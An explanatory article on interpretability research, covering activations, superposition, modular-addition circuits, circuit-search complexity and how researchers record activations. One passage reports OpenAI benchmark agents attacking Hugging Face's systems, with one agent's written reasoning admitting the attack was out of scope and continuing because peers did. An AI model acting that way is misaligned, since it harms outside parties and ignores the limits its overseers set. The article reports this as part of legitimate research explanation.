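# Recovering a neural network's internal reasoning path from snapshots of its activations

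## What a reasoning path inside a network would be

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, has chosen. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series are neural networks that take in text and produce more text, a word or part of a word at a time. To do this, the network performs an enormous amount of arithmetic, and whoever runs it on their own machines can record the result of every operation. A snapshot is a recording of the numbers present at one chosen point in the computation while the network handles one input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such systems work internally, use snapshots to find a network's reasoning path, which is the series of steps it took to get from a question to its answer.

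### Weights and activations

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron, which only loosely resembles a nerve cell. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. With inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 6 − 5 = 1, and the output is 1. With inputs of 3 and 8 and the same weights, the sum is −2, and the output is 0.

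The outputs, 1 and 0, are activations. Activations change with the input, but the weights were 2 and −1 in both cases because training sets them and they stay fixed afterward. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go into a model and the words that come out. Researchers usually treat activations as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows in a space with one dimension per entry. In a large model, a single vector has thousands of entries.

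Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* excerpts a blog post in which Anthropic's researchers wrote that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, including the simple sum each neuron performs, but not why those operations produce the behaviour they see.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. A short sum can show how one works. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what Claude models represent internally, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49.

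The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or signs. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned in training. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, the residual stream at the final "=" sign encodes little more than the token's identity and contains nothing about 4 or 17.

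Each layer then does two things. The attention step brings in information from other positions. It compares a vector computed at the "=" sign with vectors computed at the earlier positions, turns the comparisons into shares that sum to one, and adds to the stream at "=" a blend of what those positions supply, in proportion to the shares. This is the only route by which the 4, the 17, the 2 and the 7 can affect what happens at "=". The MLP step (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as a feed-forward block) looks at one position alone. It passes the vector there through a large bank of neurons of the kind described above and adds the result back. If h stands for the residual stream at one position, a layer does this:

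h becomes h + attention(h, earlier positions)

h becomes h + MLP(h)

The formulas leave out a rescaling that models apply along the way. Their plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed.

After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, called the unembedding matrix, to get one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. In this example, "49" has the highest probability. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The model makes one forward pass for each token it produces, and the program adds the chosen token to the text before starting the next pass.

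With this design, the model produces 49 in a single forward pass without writing out any steps, so any intermediate result has to be in the activations. Some of the computation can also happen before the "=" sign. The closing bracket comes after both 4 and 17, so a network could add them there and use attention to carry the sum forward.

### What the builders choose, and what they do not

In an ordinary program, a step exists because somebody wrote it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He writes that the builders of a language model instead set the basic architecture (usually a variant of the transformer), the broad type of data, and the training algorithm. The model's cognitive mechanisms emerge from these.

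Training starts with weights that are more or less random. The program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that actually comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Later rounds of training reward the model for good answers, but they too adjust weights according to results. The objective concerns the output and doesn't specify how to handle brackets, including whether to do them first. Training found whatever procedure the weights carry out for such sums because that procedure lowered the error.

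OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, compared with designing traditional software, "you're sort of growing it".

This is why a correct answer reveals so little about how the network reached it. A person would probably work out ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 by computing 21 and then 42. But one can also multiply out the bracket to get 8 and 34, add 7 to 34 to get 41, and then add 8 to get 49, without ever computing 21 or 42. Or one can work out separately that the answer ends in 9 and that it is close to 50. Training would reward any of these methods, or any mixture of them, equally.

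### Presence and use

An intermediate is a value or concept that the network computes on the way to its answer and need not state. In the sum, 21 and 42 would be intermediates if the network does the bracket first. To count as a step on the reasoning path, an intermediate has to meet two conditions. It must be present in the activations, and later computation must use it. A reasoning path is then a sequence of intermediates, each computed from earlier ones and used by later ones, that ends in the output. (It may branch, since a layer can do several things at once.)

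The 21 should count as present in a residual stream only if the network has already added the 4 and the 17, and the vector holds the result in a form that later layers can use directly. It isn't enough for both numbers to have reached the same stream, even though anyone who could read them could add them.

Saying that a network uses a value is a claim about cause and effect. Suppose an experimenter could change the 21 to 22 during the forward pass while leaving the prompt alone. If the network then doubles that number and adds 7, it should answer 51. If it multiplies out the bracket instead, the change should make no difference, even if the activations contained a 21 for some other reason.

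That second possibility does occur. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and looked in its activations for the vector associated with the word "Spanish". They found it at similar rates whatever they asked the model to do with the passage. Then they swapped that vector for the one associated with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and when they asked how to say hello, it changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

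So the same concept, present in the same form, was a step on the path to one output but not to another. The model must still have used the passage's language in some other form when continuing it, since it could hardly have written Spanish otherwise. A claim about a reasoning path is therefore always about a particular representation, at particular places in the network, for a particular output. "The model uses the fact that the text is Spanish" is true in every case here, but it doesn't identify which vector affected the output.

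For the sum, the question is whether Claude Opus 4.5 represents 21, and later 42, before it reaches 49, and whether the 49 depends on them.

### Written reasoning, activations and the causal path

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is part of the model's output and is distinct from the reasoning path inside the network. In July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read the reasoning that one of the agents had written. VandeHei and Allen report that it included an acknowledgment that the attack was outside the intended scope and a decision to carry on, with "peers doing it" among the reasons. The text is valuable evidence, and investigators could read it without examining the network's internals. But the model produced it token by token, using one forward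 pass for each token, and the text does not show what happened inside those passes.

Every token the model writes goes back in as input, so later forward passes can use it, and a written reasoning step can be a cause of the answer. A written step can also be irrelevant to the answer or omit what determined it. In a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, Google DeepMind says one aim of its interpretability tools is to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

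Activations can contain things that don't appear in the text. In the same study of Claude, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. The model copied the sentence. The researchers then applied a lens, a method for turning activations into a ranked list of words, to the activations partway through the word "crookedly". They found "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers.

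The readout by itself shows "nine" and then "seven", which suggests that the model squared three and then subtracted two but does not prove it. To show that the seven came from the nine, one would have to change the nine and see whether the seven changes. Such interventions reveal the causal path, which is different from the written text and from even a complete recording of the activations.

### Opacity to people with full access

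People call AI systems opaque, or black boxes, for several largely unrelated reasons. A company may keep its model's weights secret, which makes the model opaque to outsiders, and publishing the weights would fix this. Or someone may have the weights but not know enough mathematics or programming to analyze them, in which case they need training or an expert's help. Neither problem affects the people who built the model, because they have the weights, can record any activations they like, and have the necessary expertise.

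Their problem is closer to one the philosopher Paul Humphreys described in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, every element relevant to knowledge of the process. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to all humans because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

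A full recording of a forward pass is hard to interpret as well as large, because it contains every number but does not mark which of them, if any, represent 21. Humphreys borrows an example of the same problem from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer powerful enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of computer tape, and we would still have to work out where in it to find turbulence or temperature. The physicist at least knows the laws the molecules follow and has a concept of temperature to look for. The builder of a neural network is arguably worse off, having written neither the procedure the network follows nor a list of the concepts in it.

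In a 2026 post on natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's researchers write of Claude's activations, "We can't easily decode them to read Claude's thoughts."

This does not make the search for reasoning paths hopeless. On Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque if even one relevant element is unknown to us, but what counts as relevant varies. He notes that a step in a proof may be essential to one reader and too trivial to mention to another. Someone who asks how a model got to 49 wants the few quantities that mattered most to the answer, not every multiplication, and a person might well come to know those quantities without knowing the rest. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity in general comes in degrees, which fits what happens when researchers alter the networks. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained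 language models with most of their weights at zero, so that each part connects to few others. These models were much easier to follow but less capable for their size, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

Humphreys's weaker definition also refers to a time, and what people can read in a network changes. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that networks look opaque largely because the tools for reading them have been bad. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools and a random sample of 500 neurons, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He calls his wider audit of a newer model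 preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

If the figure holds up, it greatly changes how much of a network people can label. But labeling neurons still falls short of recovering a reasoning path. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and he doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron may respond to pointed objects and still do something different for the network when it fires together with another neuron.

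## Why complete access to the numbers does not reveal the path

A neuron's activity can be ambiguous because a network can store more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property or concept, such as "this text is in Spanish". Features often don't have their own neurons, so they can't always be read off a snapshot one by one.

### More features than dimensions

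Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens when a network stores more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. This is superposition, and it forces the features' directions to overlap. Two dimensions and three features are enough to show the trouble it causes. Picture three arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others:

A = (1, 0)

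B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To represent several features at once, the network multiplies each arrow by the strength of its feature and adds the results. If A and B have strength 1 and C is absent, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). If A and B have strength 2 and C has strength 1, the vector is again (0.5, 0.87). The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the vector. A researcher who records (0.5, 0.87) can't tell which strengths produced it, however precise the recording.

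To choose between them, the researcher has to make an assumption, usually that only a few features are active at a time (sparsity). This favours (1, 1, 0), with two active features, over (2, 2, 1), with three. But sparsity alone would favour (0, 0, −1) even more, since a single feature with a negative strength also gives (0.5, 0.87). So the researcher must also rule out negative strengths, on the grounds that a negative amount of "this text is in Spanish" makes little sense. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither comes from the recording, and they would lead to the wrong answer if the true strengths were (2, 2, 1).

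The overlap causes errors in the network's own computation only when features are active together, so it does little harm if that rarely happens. A later neuron can measure how much of A is in the vector by multiplying the vector by A entry by entry and adding up the products. When only A is active, with strength 1, this measurement gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C. Replacing negative numbers with zero, as many neurons do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When A and B are both active with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength.

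Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements. They invented data in which each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the features' directions, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalized errors in the rebuilt list, more heavily for more important features.

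With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When they were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The changes between arrangements were abrupt. For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example above. Without the ReLU, the network never used superposition and kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

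An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A residual stream with thousands of entries could therefore hold many more features than it has entries.

These were toy networks with features the researchers had made up. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the set-up. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports later toy experiments with 1,000 features. The networks again tended to represent each feature either almost fully or not at all, and to represent more frequent features better. The experiments also showed that the amount of superposition depends partly on how a network is trained, because it changes with weight decay, a training setting that pushes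 weights toward zero.

The ambiguity also arises in analyses of production models. The lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, a snapshot can be broken down into those directions in many ways. The paper uses combinations of a few directions with no negative strengths, and calls its limit on the number of directions "somewhat arbitrary". Anyone reading a snapshot this way has to make the same kind of choice as in the three-arrow example. The ambiguity doesn't prove that the model itself stores one feature per token, since the researchers chose the set of directions.

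### Neurons with several meanings

Suppose the two entries of the vector in the example are the values of two neurons. Features A, B and C all affect the first neuron's value, so that neuron has no single meaning. Feature B changes both neurons' values, so neither neuron alone represents B. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and superposition is one explanation for them.

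An individual entry in the residual stream, such as the 1,000th, need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one applied a random linear transformation, such as a rotation, to the vectors and the reverse transformation to the weights that read them, the model would behave identically, but every entry would hold a different number. The neurons inside an MLP are different because the network applies its simple rule to each one separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons. Even so, Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that neurons with one clean meaning were rare in large language models. Cammarata's recent estimate suggests that they are not rare in GPT-2 XL.

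A network can also merge two concepts into one direction. In another toy experiment, Elhage and colleagues used pairs of features that were always active together. When the network had no room for both members of a pair, it stored a single direction for their sum and discarded their difference. Someone searching that network for either concept would find a direction that responds to it, and could easily mislabel that direction.

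### An algorithm recovered from a small network

Superposition limits what a researcher can read in a snapshot. A separate difficulty is that different procedures can give the same answers, as with the sum that came to 49. The clearest evidence comes from networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It memorized those pairs quickly, but it began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the data. They then worked out how the network computed those answers.

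The embedding places each number on a circle. It turns a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. Attention and the MLP then combine the two inputs according to rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

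The result is the point on the circle for a + b. A sum that goes past a full turn still ends up in the right place, so the network doesn't need to subtract 113 explicitly. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one, because eight steps at this frequency go almost exactly once around the circle. This network added the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

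In this network, the intermediates are the cosine and sine of w(a + b). A researcher looking for a neuron whose activation increases with the sum would have missed them.

The evidence that the network uses this procedure is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, where the predicted formulas explained 93% to 98% of the variance (100% would be a perfect match). They then replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change. When they deleted everything from the final scores except the five frequencies, the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

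Researchers can largely reverse-engineer a small network, but Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort for a network that did one simple task with a single circuit. The image-generating network in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) learned modular addition from pictures. Like the network Nanda and colleagues studied, it represents its inputs as periodic features and combines them by trigonometric rules.

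### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks learn modular addition in this way and others don't. The researchers trained two small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping back to 0 at 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that it didn't depend on the input. Both learned to place the numbers on circles.

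The transformer with ordinary attention used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying values from one input by values from the other. Attention makes this multiplication possible.

The other transformer averaged the two points instead. An ordinary clock face shows why this works. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction midway between 12 and 1, as does the point halfway between 11 and 2. The point halfway between 5 and 8 lies on the opposite side of the centre, but on the same straight line. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a different line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.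 The method needs only averages and absolute values, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

The pizza method has a weakness. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The closer two inputs are to being opposite each other, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the less clearly it points to any answer. This shows up in the scores that the two methods give an answer c:

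clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza network's confidence depend on how far apart a and b are. On the clock face, the factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. They also measured how a small change to each input's vector affects the scores. An average treats its two inputs alike, so changing either should have the same effect. In the clock method, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The effects were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the one with ordinary attention.

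A snapshot of the embeddings would have shown circles in both networks. Testing only one explanation could also have misled a researcher. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle from the pizza network's embeddings, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variance in the network's scores, while the pizza formula explained about 99%. A researcher who knew only the clock formula might have concluded that it was roughly correct and that the network was noisy. For most of what a language model does, nobody has a list of alternative procedures to compare.

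Which of the two methods a network learned depended on details such as its width and how strongly it relied on attention, with sharp transitions between the methods. Some networks learned neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Several routes at once

A network can also run several copies of a method in parallel. The pizza network's embeddings contained several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another, so one circle can work where another fails.

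Such a network has no single chain of steps to find. Parallel routes also make it harder to test whether a step matters. If a researcher removes one route and the answer stays the same, that route may still have contributed, because the others may have been enough without it. Language models can also partly compensate for a missing component within the same forward pass, an effect known as self-repair. The routes in the clock network were easier to detect, because removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly.

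Some structures in a network look like part of its reasoning path but contribute little to its output. Zhong and colleagues found three more circles in the pizza network's embeddings that gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own and played no significant part in its predictions. They suspect that these circles helped early in training and that the network later stopped relying on them. The embeddings that Nanda and colleagues studied also contained a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network hardly used. A complete list of what is in the activations would include these structures along with the ones the network relies on.

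### The cost of searching for circuits

Researchers can't get around these problems by having a computer test every set of neurons to find the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the behaviour. The computer would have to switch off combinations of neurons and look for the smallest set that still gives the right output. Even the 512 neurons in the modular-addition network can form 2⁵¹² sets, a number with 155 digits, which is far too many to test.

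A cleverer search might avoid trying them all, as route-planning software avoids trying every road. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a method could be both fast and guaranteed to work. They proved that many natural versions of the problem are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows reasonably with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

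Finding a small circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-hard. Finding one that matches the network on every possible input is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch among an enormous number of inputs. Accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest does not generally help, since Adolfi and colleagues proved that several of these problems are also hard to approximate.

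A computer can answer some more modest questions quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Suppose the neurons are switched off one at a time in a fixed order. The network works at the start and fails once everything is off, so at some point switching off a neuron must break it. Testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the range finds such a neuron among 512 in about nine tests. The neurons still on just before the break form a working circuit that depends on that neuron, but the circuit might also contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

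The hardness proofs concern the worst case. They show that, unless a belief held by most computer scientists is wrong, no fast method succeeds on every possible network, including networks built to defeat it. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze. Heuristics, which usually work but carry no guarantee, can find useful circuits in them. Researchers can then test those circuits, but they cannot be sure that a circuit found this way is the smallest one.

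Given the hardness results, practical methods such as CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), and a leading rival based on interventions are unlikely to find the smallest circuit every time. The computation CircuitLasso needs grows with roughly the square of the number of places in the network that it covers, and which of the two methods needs less depends on that number. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

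### A fully recorded microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem with less data, and many have hoped that more complete recordings would solve it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that hope on a machine that engineers already understood. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip and analyzed its activity with standard methods from neuroscience.

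"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed while starting up and another did not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

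The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they displayed had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring how parts of the chip influence one another found some real connections and missed others. Another method, which reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, identified the chip's clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory, but finding these signals did not explain how the chip processes information. No method produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses its registers and arithmetic unit to carry it out.

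Much like the builders of a language model, Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a complete recording, but their analyses still fell well short of an explanation. Their results are good evidence that correlations in a large recording are unlikely to reveal an algorithm by themselves.

Jonas and Kording's results are much weaker evidence that nobody can find the algorithm. The simulation allowed any intervention, but they were testing the usual tools of neuroscience, so they only removed transistors one at a time. They also recorded only the start-up of three complicated games. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Nanda and colleagues worked under almost exactly those conditions. Their network only did modular addition, and they could run all 12,769 possible inputs and replace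 activations with the values their explanation predicted.

Experiments on a language model can be just as exact, and they are easy to run, since a researcher can repeat the same forward pass with a single activation changed. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain. But unlike a language model, the chip was designed by a small team around named parts with known functions, so Jonas and Kording could compare every finding with the correct answer.

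## Choosing which activations to record

Researchers who study language models usually start with a narrower question than Jonas and Kording did, and use it to choose which activations to record. For the sum in the first section, the question is whether a model represents 21 before it reaches 49.

### Prompts, hooks and replay

One recording of "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" can't answer this. Each layer produces thousands of numbers, and some of them would fit almost any pattern by chance. The researcher needs other prompts to compare it with, called a contrasting set:

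( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 = 49, by way of 21

( 5 + 16 ) * 2 + 7 = 49, by way of 21

( 4 + 17 ) * 3 + 7 = 70, by way of 21

( 4 + 18 ) * 2 + 5 = 49, by way of 22

Activations that represent 21 should be alike in the first three sums and different in the last. Activations that represent the answer should instead differ only in the third sum. Four prompts are still too few, because the last sum also ends in 5 rather than 7, which might itself cause a difference in the activations. With a few hundred sums in which the other numbers vary freely, the effects of such incidental differences mostly cancel out.

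Changing one thing at a time is harder in ordinary language, because a prompt that asks for a different method also has different wording. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations depend on the method it uses to solve a problem. They wrote prompts asking for particular methods on 50 problems. To check the effect of wording alone, they added two paraphrases of each problem that left the method open. Asking for a different method usually moved the activations into a different group in seven of the eight model conditions, while paraphrasing mostly did not.

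The researcher records activations with hooks. A hook is a small piece of code attached to one part of the network. Each time that part produces an output, the hook copies it and lets the computation continue. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), a hook of a few lines saves the last token's vector from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Layer numbering starts at 0, so this is the 17th layer. The researcher stores each vector with its prompt, layer and token position.

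For a long written answer, researchers often use replay, which means running the prompt and the model's finished answer through the network again in a single pass. Goudarzi and colleagues had each model solve 3,800 mathematics problems, then took their measurements from a replay of each solution. Attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so the activations at each position match those from the original run, apart from rounding. Replay also guarantees that every measurement concerns the same solution. Without it, a model that picks its tokens partly at random might solve the problem differently each time.

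Replaying a run requires the exact tokens, because the tokenizer may split saved text differently the second time. Researchers can also easily look one position too late. The forward pass that produced "49" ended at the "=" sign, so the relevant snapshot is the one at "=". The snapshot at "49" comes from the pass that predicts the next token.

### The site within a layer

The tool in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. The residual stream is the usual first choice because it holds everything that later layers receive. If an earlier layer computes a 21 and a later layer uses it, the 21 has to be in the stream between those layers, at some token position. But the stream accumulates each layer's output, so a snapshot after layer 40 doesn't show whether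 layer 12 or layer 40 added the 21.

The attention and MLP outputs show what a layer added to the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's total contribution by subtracting the residual stream before the layer from the residual stream after it. A researcher who wants to distinguish what attention brought in from other positions and what the MLP computed must also record either output.

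Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each makes its own comparisons between positions and supplies its own blend. Recording the heads separately helps to establish where a piece of information came from, but the researcher must either record every head or already know which ones matter. *vLLM Hook* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example settings file that lists 41 heads in layers 6 to 19 of a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), and someone has to find those heads in earlier experiments.

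Recording only a short list of heads can also miss computation that is spread widely across the network. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models still answer correctly when part of the prompt is damaged. They trained a ten-layer model on number sequences and switched off all eight heads in one layer at a time. Averaged over the layers they tried, accuracy hardly fell. The effects they were tracking built up gradually in the residual stream.

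### Early, middle and late layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, but after the same changes to middle layers, the models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works in four stages. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers, up to about the middle, build features from the context. Later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice by removing obsolete features. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

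Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the computation at later tokens, although those layers mattered as much as earlier ones for predicting the current token. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result held in other Llama and Qwen models. It suggests looking in the first half of the network for an intermediate result that is used at later tokens, such as 21, and in the second half for how the model computes its next token.

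The evidence is less clear on whether later steps of a calculation happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this when they erased the stream at individual tokens of an arithmetic problem. Every token, including those for later steps, stayed important until about the middle of the network. Yet in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in earlier layers than "seven". The models and methods differ, and neither result may hold for a new model, so it makes more sense to record every layer for a few prompts first and then narrow the range. A researcher using a lens is also limited to the layers where its readouts make sense.

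### Token positions and averages

Many researchers record activations only at the last token of the prompt. The model produces its answer there, and every prompt has a last token, so prompts of different lengths are easy to compare. But the network may do important computation at earlier tokens. If it adds 4 and 17 at the closing bracket of an arithmetic prompt, a recording made only at "=" will miss the addition and capture at most its result.

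Garg and Beck measured how the important positions change with depth by replacing activations from a damaged prompt with those from the intact one, a few positions at a time, and checking the effect on the answer. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, replacing a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacing undamaged positions had more effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from the last position. They saw the same general shift in pretrained language models. Recording only the last token is therefore reasonable in late layers but risky in early ones.

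Averaging over many prompts removes incidental effects of wording, but it can also obscure the reasoning path. If a network solves some sums by one procedure and others by another, the average describes neither. Goudarzi and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a solution, which suits a comparison between whole solutions but discards the order of the steps. Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over their prompts instead of the average, because the model might use some late layers only for the rare problems that need them.

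### What it costs to keep everything

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, each of which takes up 2 bytes. One snapshot per layer therefore comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes for every token. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 13 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A million tokens take 1.3 terabytes, and adding the attention and MLP outputs triples that. Keeping a single layer cuts the cost to 16 kilobytes per token.

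Attention shares take up much more space, because every head has one for each pair of positions. This model has 64 heads per layer, so an answer of 10,000 tokens involves about 256 billion shares, or some 500 gigabytes. Fast attention software never writes them out in full, and Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) say in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that even their own recording tool can't capture them unless someone rewrites that software. Ko and colleagues instead save the queries and keys, which are the vectors that attention compares, and recalculate the shares they need.

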